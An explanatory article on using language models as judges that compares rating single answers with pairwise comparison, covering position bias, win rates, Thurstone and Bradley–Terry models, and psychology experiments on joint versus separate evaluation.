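# Comparative and absolute prompting of language models as judges

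## Rating one item and comparing two

A large language model is a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can also evaluate writing. A user supplies an essay, an answer or a job application with a question such as "How clear is this?", and the model returns a verdict. A model used this way is a judge model, and papers often call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". In absolute prompting, the user gives the model one item and asks for a rating (papers also call this pointwise evaluation, absolute scoring or single-answer grading). In comparative prompting, the user puts two items in the same prompt and asks how they compare (also called pairwise, contrastive or side-by-side evaluation). The choice matters because a difference that hardly shows in separate ratings can look large when the model sees both items together.

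Judge models became popular because human judgment is slow and expensive. An early systematic study, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), used GPT-4 and other models to judge chatbots' answers and checked the verdicts against human votes. Judge models are still commonly used to rank chatbots, including for public leaderboards. Developers also use them to label training data. The judge marks which of two answers is better, and developers use these labels to train another model, often by training a reward model first. A reward model is typically a language model that outputs a single score for a response instead of text.

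Screening is a third use. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in language models, used GPT-4o to rate each response for adherence to human values, and for coherence so that the researchers could filter out nonsense. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) concerns judges that grade students' solutions to mathematics problems. An employer can use the same kind of prompt to screen job applications.

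### One pair of answers, judged three ways

Suppose a customer asks a shop whether it is too late to return a kettle bought three weeks ago. One chatbot answers, "No. Bring it back within 30 days with the receipt for a full refund." Another answers, "Not at all! Just bring it back within 30 days with the receipt for a full refund." A researcher wants to know how polite the two answers are.

Under absolute prompting the researcher sends two separate prompts, identical except for the answer they contain:

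> Rate the politeness of this answer from 1 (very rude) to 7 (very polite). Reply with the number only.

A judge that rates two answers separately might give both a 6. Each rating places an answer on a scale, so the researcher can compare it with the ratings of a thousand other answers. However, the ratings don't show differences smaller than one step of the scale. The prompt also contains nothing to compare the answer with, so the judge has to interpret the scale anew each time.

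Forced choice puts both answers into one prompt and allows no tie:

> Here are two answers, A and B. Which one is more polite? Reply with A or B only.

In a comparison, the judge outputs one letter, such as B, which shows only which answer it preferred. The letter doesn't show whether the answers were good or bad, or how strong the preference was. A judge with no preference must still choose a letter unless the prompt allows a tie. Many comparative prompts do, including the standard prompt of Zheng and colleagues.

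In side-by-side scoring the prompt again contains both answers, but each gets its own number:

> Here are two answers, A and B. Rate the politeness of each from 1 (very rude) to 7 (very polite). Reply with the score of A, then the score of B.

A judge that sees two items together and scores each one might return 5 and 7. The researcher still learns how high each item scored and how large the gap is, and the judge can still give equal scores. But the scores are no longer independent. An answer that gets a 5 next to a very warm answer might have gotten a 6 next to a curt one, so scores from different pairs are hard to combine into one ranking. The second score can also depend on the first, because a language model generates each part of its output based on everything before it.

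Side-by-side scoring also helps researchers work out why prompting methods give different results. Unlike absolute prompting, it shows the model both answers, and unlike forced choice, it asks for scores instead of a winner. If the gap between two answers' scores is wider under side-by-side scoring than under absolute prompting, the likely cause is the presence of the other answer, since the scale is the same. If a preference appears only under forced choice, the requirement to pick a winner may be the cause.

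The methods also differ in how many judgments they need. Rating ten answers takes ten judgments, but comparing every pair takes 45, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. However, Zheng and colleagues expected absolute scores to shift more than comparative verdicts when the judge model changes.

### Scales, ties and win rates

Rating scales for judge models commonly run from 1 to 5, 1 to 7, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100. A longer scale does not necessarily produce finer scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values when scoring answers from 0 to 100. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, found that one number dominates on some tasks, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and that models usually output whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals. Both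 patterns produce ties, which under absolute prompting means that two items receive the same score.

A tie can mean that the items are equal on the criterion or that the judge failed to tell them apart. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of judges that assess how relevant a passage is to a search query, found ties of the second kind even under comparative prompting with a tie option. The judges declared more ties as the gap in relevance between the passages narrowed, even though one passage was still more relevant.

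Liu and colleagues proposed a way to recover some of what whole numbers throw away. Before a language model writes its next token (a short piece of text, such as a word or a number), it computes a probability for every token it could write. When the prompt calls for a rating, those probabilities show how the model divides its weight among the possible ratings. The token-weighted score is the average rating under these probabilities:

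score = p(s₁) × s₁ + p(s₂) × s₂ + … + p(sₙ) × sₙ

where s₁ to sₙ are the ratings on the scale and p(sᵢ) is the probability of each. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* gives a small example: a judge that puts 60% on "30" and 40% on "40" yields 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34.

In the kettle example, the judge might give the ratings 5, 6 and 7 probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10% for the plainer answer, and 10%, 60% and 30% for the warmer one. The most likely rating is 6 for both, so the ordinary scores tie, but the token-weighted scores are 5.9 and 6.2. Some providers do not reveal token probabilities, so Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the same rating 20 times and used the frequencies instead. The weighted average does not show how uncertain the judge is, since a judge split evenly between 1 and 7 produces the same score of 4 as a judge that is certain of 4.

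Researchers usually summarize comparisons with a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge chooses one kind of item. If the warmer answer wins in 90 of 100 such pairs, warm answers have a win rate of 90%, where 50% would mean no preference. Researchers either leave out ties or count each as half a win. A win rate measures how often one side wins, not by how much, so a 90% win rate does not show that warm answers are much more polite.

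That loss matters when comparisons are used in training. *RankBuffer* (2026), a paper on rewards for open-ended writing, describes one scheme in which the judge compares every pair in a group of answers. The scheme ranks the answers by win rate and rewards each according to its rank. With four answers and no ties, the rewards are 1, ⅓, −⅓ and −1, not counting a separate reward for correct format. These rewards are the same even if the four answers are nearly indistinguishable, as long as the judge ranks them consistently.

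### Position bias and asking twice

Comparative prompting can introduce position bias, a tendency to favour an item because of its place in the prompt. Rating a single item avoids this problem because there is no second item to put before or after it. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two answers about business etiquette in Japan. GPT-4 chose the first one and called it more detailed. When they reversed the order, it chose the other answer, which was now first, and called that one more detailed.

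Their prompt had told the judge not to let the order matter, so such an instruction is clearly no guarantee. The usual remedy is to ask twice, reversing the order the second time. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of judge models, notes that this has also become common in labelling training data. One way to combine the two verdicts is the cautious rule of Zheng and colleagues, which counts a win only if the same answer wins in both orders and otherwise records a tie. Another is to average them. Suppose the judge gives the plainer kettle answer a 70% probability of being better when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 55%, and any general pull towards one position cancels out because each answer has been in each position once. Averaging also works for side-by-side scores. In a large study, one can instead assign the order at random and ask only once, relying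 on position effects to even out across the comparisons.

Verdicts can change for reasons other than the position of the answers. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) lists position bias beside two other forms of inconsistency: different verdicts when the same prompt is repeated, and cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. To isolate position bias, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtracted the verdicts that change on plain repetition from those that change when the answers swap places. The difference was at most 6 in 100 verdicts for five language models of 2026, against 37 and 21 for two models of 2024, so the bias has nearly gone from current models of that class. They also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer and writes no text. All eight had the bias,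 with up to 24 changed verdicts in 100.

Small open models show a similar order effect. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) ran four of them on pairs from JudgeBench, a test set for judge models, and between 32% and 50% of the verdicts changed when the order was reversed. One of the two verdicts on such a pair must be wrong, so it is sensible to record a tie. But a stable verdict is only limited evidence of a correct one, since the verdicts that didn't change matched the reference answer only 60% to 69% of the time.

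Reversing the order of the answers also doesn't remove a preference for something in an answer itself. If the exclamation mark in "Not at all!" makes the judge more likely to choose that answer, it will do so in either position.

### Exaggeration and detection

Even with position under control, a judge can rate two answers almost equally and still pick the same one in nearly every comparison. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, calls this the pairwise–pointwise gap. Two OpenAI models judged pairs of good answers to 29 questions, 50 times in each format, with the order varying at random. The average ratings of the two answers to a question differed by about 0.2 points for one judge and 0.4 for the other, on a scale from 1 to 10. Yet on half of the questions, the judge's most frequent verdict occurred in at least 94% of the comparisons, while on others it was close to a coin toss.

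Amplification is a neutral name for a larger measured preference under comparative than under absolute prompting, whatever the cause. It does not imply an error. The term does not cover cases where the two formats favor different items. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents such reversals, in which the item with the lower separate score wins the direct comparison.

Amplification can be a fault or an improvement. Suppose the two kettle answers from before each get a separate rating of 6, but the judge picks the warmer one in 95 of 100 comparisons. If the question was which answer is more polite, the judge is probably right, because "Not at all!" is a little friendlier than "No" and whole-number ratings were too coarse to show it. This is detection, meaning amplification that arises because separate ratings were too coarse or too noisy to show a difference that exists. If the question was which answer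 is more accurate, a tie was the correct result, because both answers state the same rule about the same 30 days. The 95 wins then reflect tone, which has no bearing on accuracy. This is exaggeration, meaning amplification that goes beyond any difference relevant to the question asked.

The ratings and the win rate are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell the cases apart. The cases differ in a fact about the answers and the criterion, which someone has to establish independently of the judge.

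A judge comparing two answers can both detect a real difference and exaggerate it, so picking the right winner doesn't show that the gap between the scores is accurate. For example, when scoring for politeness, the judge might correctly rate the warmer answer higher but overstate the difference by giving it a 7 and the plainer one a 2.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that comparison amplifies subtle and often unimportant differences, such as tone or style. Landesberg argues that many ties between separate scores occur because the judge's output is coarse, and that the same judge can tell the items apart when asked directly, but grants that comparison can amplify a judge's biases on some tasks. They disagree less than it seems, because they studied different material. In their controlled test, Tripathi and colleagues used answers that followed instructions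 equally well but differed in an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone, so any consistent preference had to be exaggeration. Landesberg used pairs of answers whose reference scores usually differed, so a tie usually meant that the judge had missed a difference.

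## How a small difference can become a large preference in theory

Psychologists studied a version of this problem long before language models existed, because people are also inconsistent when they judge weights, shades of grey or handwriting. Their models of comparison help explain how a small difference can become a large preference, which can happen in at least four ways. Random error can be small compared with the difference, separate ratings can be too coarse to show it, the judge can weigh criteria differently when it sees both items, and seeing one item can push the other's score further from the first's. Several of these can happen at once.

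### Low noise and forced choice

An observer who compares the same two items many times does not always choose the same one. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that the impression an item makes varies from one occasion to the next, and that the observer chooses whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. The law allows no "equal" verdicts, so it models forced choice.

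Suppose A's average impression is higher than B's by Δ points, and each impression varies around its average with a standard deviation of σ. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average, so σ is the judge's noise. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the impressions has a standard deviation of σ√2, and

P(A chosen) = Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution (the bell curve) that lies below x. Thurstone set out five versions of the law, and this is the simplest, Case V.

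If A leads by 0.1 points, it wins 56% of the comparisons when σ = 0.5, 76% when σ = 0.1, and 92% when σ = 0.05. The win rate depends on the size of the gap relative to the noise, so with a very consistent judge, almost any gap can produce a win rate near 100%. The exception is a gap of exactly zero, which gives 50% regardless of the noise.

A small difference in ratings can appear as a large preference in forced choices even if the judge's evaluation of each item stays the same. A researcher who averaged many precise ratings would find a gap of 0.1, while another who ran forced choices on the same judge would find a 92% win rate.

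Win rates are also hard to compare across items, because equal gaps in quality give equal win rates only when the noise is equal. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another of Thurstone's papers, gives the hypothetical example of two handwriting specimens that are equally far above a third in average excellence, but one is more ambiguous. The ambiguous one might beat the third in 70% or 80% of judgments, but not in 90% or 95%.

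Research on judge models often uses a close relative of Thurstone's formula, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a positive worth π:

P(A chosen) = π_A / (π_A + π_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

where s is the logarithm of π. One of its inventors, Ralph Bradley, in *Paired Comparisons* (1982), credits Ernst Zermelo with an earlier version for chess in 1929 and notes that it gives very similar results to Thurstone's model in practice.

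Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, multiply the gap s_A − s_B by a factor γ, the judge's sensitivity. For a gap of 0.1, a γ of 1 gives A a win rate of 52%, a γ of 10 gives 73% and a γ of 25 gives 92%. Only the product of γ and the gap affects the result. A win rate of 92% therefore fits a γ of 25 with a gap of 0.1 and a γ of 1 with a gap of 2.5 equally well, and more comparisons of the same kind cannot show which is right. Xu and colleagues also caution that γ does not measure correctness. A high γ means only that the judge separates items decisively, whatever it is responding to.

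Low noise therefore lets the judge detect a small, real difference on the criterion, but it also makes the judge consistently wrong when the gap comes from an irrelevant feature.

Comparison may also reduce the noise itself. Experiments in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) showed that a single rating typically contains more random error than a single comparison. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) therefore gives the two methods separate noise levels. Because a score can carry more information than a comparison, the paper examines how much less noisy comparisons must be to outperform scores.

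One reason for lower noise is that some errors affect both items. As Thurstone pointed out, an observer in a generous mood will overrate both specimens, which doesn't affect the winner. The full law accounts for this with r, the correlation between the two errors, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is high when they rise and fall together. The law replaces σ√2 with √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B). With σ = 0.5 for both items, a gap of 0.1 gives a win rate of 56% if the errors are independent but 67% if their correlation is 0.9. Under absolute prompting, the errors come from separate prompts and are less likely to cancel.

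Judge models do have such errors. In tests of 12 of them, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that one rating in five, and often more, differed from the judge's most frequent rating of the same answer. Comparison can make a judge more or less consistent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured how widely judges spread their probability over the possible verdicts, with the verdicts rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning first, the average standard deviation was 0.039 when it scored texts separately and 0.002 when it named the better of two. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, the corresponding figures were 0.060 and 0.215. These figures are based on a single line of reasoning for each judgment, so they leave out any variation between one line of reasoning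 and another.

Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model show how low noise can affect a win rate, but they don't fully describe how a language model chooses. Both give each item a single score and add independent noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven language models and found that no model of this kind could account for the cycles in the language models' choices, even with the order and wording of the prompt held fixed.

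### Coarse scales

Suppose a judge's impressions are 5.3 for A and 5.2 for B, and the prompt asks for whole numbers. Both round to 5, so absolute prompting gives a tie. In a forced choice, with independent normal noise of σ = 0.05 on each impression, A wins 92% of the time.

*AGORA* (2026), a method for combining the ratings of several judges, uses a standard model of such scales. Each item has an underlying quality θ, and a series of thresholds divides the range of θ into categories. The probability that a rating reaches category k or higher is

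P(rating ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αθ − β_k))

where β_k sets the threshold for category k and α is the judge's sensitivity to quality. The thresholds differ between judges and need not be evenly spaced. One judge may give a 6 to a wide band of answers that another divides into 5s, 6s and 7s.

Noise can reveal a difference that rounding would hide. With σ = 0.5, A's impression rises above 5.5 more often than B's, so A gets more 6s, and over many repeated ratings the averages are very close to 5.3 and 5.2. With σ = 0.05, virtually every rating is a 5, so the averages are practically equal. Repeating whole-number ratings therefore helps least for judges with very little noise, even though their comparisons are the most decisive.

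Rounding does less harm when ratings are averaged over many pairs. If the impressions are spread evenly along the scale, a gap of 0.1 falls on both sides of a rounding point in one pair out of ten. The ratings in that pair differ by a whole point, so the average gap is still 0.1. However, judge models' ratings often cluster. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) found that 61% of GPT-4.1-nano's scores for 480 answers were exactly 0.85.

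As with the kettle answers, the token probabilities often still show a difference that the ratings hide. Wang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o's most likely ratings for two answers tied on a scale from 1 to 9, scores weighted by token probability picked the answer labelled as better 72% of the time.

Comparison can recover such differences too. Landesberg took pairs of answers that GPT-5 had scored equally but whose reference scores differed, and asked the same model to compare the two answers in each pair. It picked the better answer in 78.5% of the pairs, and was right more often when the difference in reference scores was larger. Thurstone's model predicts this pattern if rounding has hidden a real gap, and the result is good evidence that the comparisons detected real differences.

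Coarse scores can even reverse the order of two responses. Suppose response A has a 40% probability of a 5, 25% of a 4 and 35% of a 3, while response B has probabilities of 35%, 50% and 15% for the same ratings. The most likely rating is 5 for A and 4 for B, but B has the higher average (4.20 versus 4.05). *TrustJudge* attributes the contradictions it found between separate scores and direct comparisons mainly to information lost on a 5-point scale. When this happens, the direct comparison may be more accurate than the separate scores.

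Coarse scales can still cause exaggeration if the judge scores the items side by side. If its impressions are 5.3 and 5.2 but it can give only whole numbers, it must report either a tie or a gap of at least one point. If it gives 6 and 5 to show its slight preference, it picks the right winner but reports a gap ten times too large.

### Changed weights

A verdict usually depends on more than one criterion. Suppose A leads by 1 point on quality and B leads by 2 points on style. If quality has a weight of 0.8 and style 0.2, A is ahead by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, B is ahead by 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 points. With the same scores, the winner changes when the weight of quality drops below two thirds.

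If absolute prompting used the first weights and comparative prompting the second, the preference would reverse. The same shift amplifies a preference when the two answers tie on quality. If B then leads by 2 points on style, its overall lead grows from 0.4 points when style has a weight of 0.2 to 0.8 points when it has a weight of 0.4.

Weights might shift because features that two answers share give no reason to choose between them, so the judge is left with the features that differ. Experiments on people have found such shifts. A similar effect may explain a pattern that Bradley noticed in tests of food and consumer products. When the Bradley–Terry model fitted the results badly, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, and this may have swayed comparisons involving those products. A single score per product can't capture that effect, because the characteristic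 matters more in some comparisons than in others.

Whether changed weights cause exaggeration depends on the question. If the question is about accuracy, style should have no weight, so B's lead of 0.4 was already an error, and comparison doubled it. But a judge that sees two solutions to the same problem may notice that one skips a step and so give more weight to completeness, which is an improvement if completeness is part of the question.

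### Contrast

A grey square looks lighter next to a black one than next to a white one. Psychologists call this contrast, and something similar could happen to scores when a judge sees two answers together. Suppose the answers get 5.4 and 5.0 when the judge rates them separately. If each score then moves away from the other by half the gap, they become 5.6 and 4.8, and the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.8. If each score moves by a fraction c of the gap, the new gap is 1 + 2c times the old one.

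Thurstone treated contrast as a negative correlation between errors. When one handwriting specimen strikes the observer as unusually fine, the other seems a little worse than usual. In that case, Thurstone wrote, the law gives "an exaggerated psychological difference". This happens because the same win rate implies a larger gap when the errors are negatively correlated. With σ = 0.1 for both items, a win rate of 76% implies a gap of 0.10 if the errors are independent and 0.12 if their correlation is −0.5.

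Thurstone's untested conjecture was that contrast is slight for complex things such as handwriting and strongest when items differ only in the quality being judged. If this holds for judge models, contrast would matter most for texts that researchers have matched in every respect but one. However, Thurstone also expected little contrast between items that are close together, as matched texts often are.

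If contrast stretches every gap by the same factor, it doesn't change which item is ahead. It can double the gap in side-by-side scores without changing the forced-choice win rate. It also can't create a preference between two items that seem equal to the judge, because a gap of zero stays zero when multiplied.

The wider gap is an exaggeration if the gap between the separate ratings was accurate. But separate ratings may understate real differences, as when a judge gives nearly everything a 6, and contrast could then bring the gap closer to the truth. Distinguishing these two cases requires an outside measure of how large the difference is.

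### How Cohen's d can grow without the gap

Rating scales differ between studies, so researchers often divide a score gap by a standard deviation. The result is Cohen's d, and by convention 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the texts come in pairs, such as the same message in two dialects, there are several standard deviations to choose from. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, use the standard deviation of the differences within pairs:

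d = Δ / √(SD_A² + SD_B² − 2r × SD_A × SD_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. It is high when messages that score well in one version also score well in the other.

Suppose the gap is 0.3 points and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 1. If the two sets correlate at 0.5, the denominator is 1 and d is 0.30. If they correlate at 0.9, the denominator falls to 0.45 and d rises to 0.67. The same 0.3-point gap therefore goes from a fairly small effect to a medium one by the usual labels.

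Side-by-side scoring can raise the correlation between the two scores. The judge writes both in one output, so a strict reading of the scale will lower both. A researcher who looks only at d could then conclude that comparison more than doubled the bias, when it only made the two scores move together.

Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives an invented example in which two films get average ratings of 8.7 and 7.7. If the ratings come from two separate groups of ten people, d is 1.13, and there is a 79% chance that a random rating of the better film is higher than a random rating of the other. If the same ten people rated both films, the paired d is 1.50 and the corresponding figure is 93%. For comparisons across studies, Lakens generally recommends dividing the mean difference by the average of the two standard deviations or correcting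 for the correlation. Either method gives 0.30 in both of the cases above.

The paired d is a legitimate measure, but it reflects how consistent the differences are more than how large they are. If the differences are normally distributed, A scores higher than its partner in a fraction Φ(d) of pairs, or 62% for a d of 0.30 and 75% for 0.67. If contrast doubles every difference, d stays the same, because the average difference and the standard deviation of the differences both double.

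Kondapally and colleagues also report the average absolute difference, which they call the counterfactual fairness gap. It counts differences in opposite directions, which would cancel out in d. But noise alone makes it positive. If two texts have the same average score and each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the gap averages 0.56.

### Tests that tell the causes apart

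A study should report both d and the raw gap, along with the standard deviations, because d and the raw gap can change for different reasons. It also helps to run side-by-side scoring and forced choice on the same pairs. The table compares the results expected from each cause acting alone with those predicted from the separate ratings.

| Cause | Gap in side-by-side scores | Forced-choice win rate | Paired d |
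|---|---|---|---|
| Less noise | about the same | higher | higher |
| Coarse separate ratings | zero, or at least one point on a whole-number scale | higher if the ratings tied | hard to predict |
| More weight on a feature that only one item has | wider | higher | higher |
| Contrast that stretches every gap equally | wider | the same | the same |

To use the win rate this way, a researcher needs to know what win rate the separate ratings predict. One method is to rate each item many times and count how often a random rating of A beats a random rating of B, with a tie counting as half a win. Token probabilities can replace the repeated ratings. Sood also derives win rates from separate scores, but first uses a small set of trusted labels to learn how often a given score difference corresponds to a win.

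In the kettle example, the judge gave the ratings 5, 6 and 7 probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10% for the plainer answer and 10%, 60% and 30% for the warmer one. If we draw one rating for each answer, the warmer one is ahead 39% of the time, the plainer one is ahead 14% of the time, and they tie 47% of the time. Counting each tie as half a win, the predicted win rate for the warmer answer is 39% plus half of 47%, or about 62%. If it actually wins 95 of 100 comparisons, the separate ratings alone don't explain the result.

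Less noise could be enough to explain the large preference. The token-weighted scores differ by 0.3 points, and the ratings have a standard deviation of just under 0.6. In Thurstone's formula, σ would have to fall to about 0.13 for that gap to give a 95% win rate. Side-by-side scores can test this explanation, ideally with token weighting so that rounding doesn't distort them. If they still differ by about 0.3, less noise is a sufficient explanation, but if the gap is much wider, changed weights or contrast probably contributed.

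None of this shows whether the amplification is exaggeration. Researchers can test this with pairs that they know are equal on the criterion but differ in an irrelevant feature, as Tripathi and colleagues did. The prompt should allow ties, because a judge that must choose may base its choice on a trivial feature that it would otherwise ignore.

A judge's win rate can depend heavily on how researchers count ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces the main ways of adding ties to these models. Glenn and David added a threshold to Thurstone's model in 1960, and Rao and Kupper did the same for Bradley–Terry in 1967. A tie occurs when the difference between the two impressions is below the threshold. The judge with a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.05 picks A in 92% of forced choices. If it instead declares a tie whenever the impressions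 differ by less than 0.2 points, it ties 92% of the comparisons and picks A in the other 8%. Leaving out the ties gives A a win rate of almost 100%, while counting each tie as half a win gives 54%. Tie rates vary widely in real experiments, so a win rate is hard to interpret without the tie rate.

Pairs of equally good responses are a poor test for contrast, which only enlarges differences that the judge already sees. To find out whether a side-by-side gap is too wide, researchers need pairs with a known difference, such as two solutions that experts have marked differently.

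Reversing the order rules out position bias, but averaging the two win rates pulls the result towards 50%, so a judge with strong position bias can appear to have a weaker preference than it does. Suppose A leads B by 2 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and coming first adds 2 to either one's score. A then wins 98% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, which averages to 74%. Without position bias, A would have won 88%. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends adding a term for position to the Bradley–Terry model instead of averaging, so that the model estimates A's lead and the advantage of coming first separately.

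## What experiments on people found about joint and separate judgment

Papers on judge models often explain amplification by citing older experiments on people. Psychologists call it separate evaluation when a person judges one option without seeing the other, and joint evaluation when one person judges both side by side. In many of these experiments, people in the joint condition gave each option its own price or rating, so the closest equivalent for a judge model is side-by-side scoring.

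### Attributes that are hard to judge alone

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine they were studying music and wanted to buy a used music dictionary for between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries, but among students who saw only one, those who saw the smaller, intact dictionary offered more on average. The evidence for a difference between the two groups who saw only one dictionary was weak (p = 0.1), but the evidence for a reversal between separate and joint evaluation was strong (p < 0.001).

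Lower noise can't explain a reversal, because in Thurstone's model it moves a win rate further from 50% but never across it. The students who saw both dictionaries probably weighted the features differently from those who saw only one.

Hsee explains this with the evaluability hypothesis. An attribute is hard to evaluate independently if someone who sees only one value of it can't tell how good that value is. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is a flaw. A student who sees one dictionary therefore judges it mostly by its cover. A student who sees both learns that one has twice as many entries as the other, and gives the number of entries more weight.

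Preferences also reversed when 112 students set a salary for a programmer who would work in a language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in KY, while the other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports that students who saw only one candidate offered an average of $32,700 to the one with high grades and $26,800 to the experienced one. Students who saw both offered $31,200 and $33,200 respectively. Comparison made the gap smaller here, from $5,900 in favour of the candidate with high grades to $2,000 in favour of the experienced one, because it gave more weight to experience, which favoured the candidate who had been behind.

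Hsee checked that grades were easier to evaluate than the number of programs. Students who had seen only one candidate rated how clear an idea they had of what each figure meant, from 1 (none) to 4 (clear). The ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programs.

Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed how easy an attribute was to judge. Hsee described two CD players to 202 students. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. All the students knew that less distortion means better sound. Among students who saw only one player, offers were higher for the 20-disc player ($256 to $212), but those who saw both offered more for the better-sounding 5-disc player ($228 to $204). Other students also read that distortion in most players ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%. This information removed the reversal, and offers were higher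 for the 5-disc player whether students saw one player ($222 to $177) or both ($222 to $186).

Information of this kind can widen the gap between separate ratings without any comparison. Hsee and colleagues had 294 students each rate one applicant's academic potential from 0 to 10, based on a score in an unfamiliar exam. When students knew nothing else about the exam, the average rating was only 0.7 points higher for a score of 1,400 than for a score of 1,100. The gap was 2.3 points when they knew that the average score was 1,250, and 5.3 when they knew that 1,100 was the worst possible score and 1,400 the best. Separate ratings can therefore miss a difference, even on a very fine scale, if the judge doesn't know what the values mean.

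Joint judgment is sometimes clearly better. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued 24 intact pieces more highly than 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones. The larger set included the same 24 pieces, so a buyer could throw away the broken ones and still have more. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one.

In other cases it is debatable whether joint or separate judgment is better. Hsee and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, in which people imagined settling a dispute with a neighbour. One settlement gave them $600 and the neighbour $800, and the other gave each side $500. When people saw both, 75% found the unequal split more acceptable. When they rated settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal split higher. Comparison made it obvious that the unequal split gave them $100 more, but whether that should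 outweigh equal treatment is a moral question.

### When comparison overstates a difference

A person choosing between two houses compares them but then lives in only one. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) argue that people in this position overestimate how much some differences will matter to them later. In one experiment, 249 students imagined selling a book of their own poems on campus. One group saw four sales figures together and rated from 1 to 9 how happy they would be with each. Four other groups each saw one figure.

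| Copies sold | Average rating, all four seen together | Average rating, one seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 2.18 |
| 80 | 3.34 | 7.14 |
| 160 | 6.26 | 7.57 |
| 240 | 8.54 | 7.86 |

Between 80 and 240 copies, ratings rise by 5.2 points in the joint condition but only 0.7 in the separate conditions. Between no copies and 80, they rise more in the separate conditions, by 5.0 points compared with 1.7. A contrast effect that stretches every gap equally can't produce this pattern. Students who saw four cases may have spread their ratings over the whole scale, which left less room for a rise between no copies and 80.

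Hsee and Zhang explain the effect by proposing that people who see a single value can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or bad. Separate ratings therefore change sharply where values go from bad to good, and very little elsewhere. Joint evaluation tends to overstate differences of degree, such as selling 240 copies rather than 160, but not differences of kind, such as selling some copies rather than none. The effect should also disappear when people know an attribute well. When Hsee and Zhang replaced the sales figures with letter grades, which students can easily judge one at a time, the joint and separate ratings were nearly identical.

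Another experiment, with 243 students in China, measured how people felt after a real experience. The two options were to write about a personal failure while eating a 15-gram chocolate or about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Some students chose for others who would know of only one option, and were told to make them as happy as possible. Of the students who chose, 65% picked the failure with the larger chocolate. But students who got that option rated their experience at −0.71 on average, on a scale from −4 to 4, compared with 2.41 for those who got the success and the smaller chocolate.

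The choosers correctly predicted that writing about the success would be more pleasant, but they were wrong about the chocolate. They predicted ratings of 2.67 for the larger piece and 0.47 for the smaller. The people who ate the pieces rated them 1.65 and 1.94, which was not a significant difference.

This is a clear case of exaggeration, because the question was how people who saw one option would feel, and the researchers measured that. The same standard suits some uses of judge models. A chatbot's user usually reads only one answer, so side-by-side scores may overstate how much a difference in politeness would matter to them.

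Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated the book-sales experiment and found the same overestimate for differences of degree. They also repeated a second experiment. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Distinction Bias*, lists the overall outcome for the original paper as mixed. The result for imagined book sales is therefore better supported than the general claim.

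### Choice and the most important attribute

The form of the answer can matter even when people always see both options. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988), Tversky, Sattath and Slovic compared choice with matching, in which a person adjusts one option until the two are equally attractive. They found that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they match, a pattern called the prominence effect.

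Suppose a reliable laptop costs $900 and a less reliable one costs $600. A buyer is asked what price would make the reliable laptop exactly as attractive as the other, and says $800. That answer implies that the cheaper laptop is the better deal when the reliable one costs $900. But the same buyer may choose the reliable laptop when asked to pick one, because reliability matters most.

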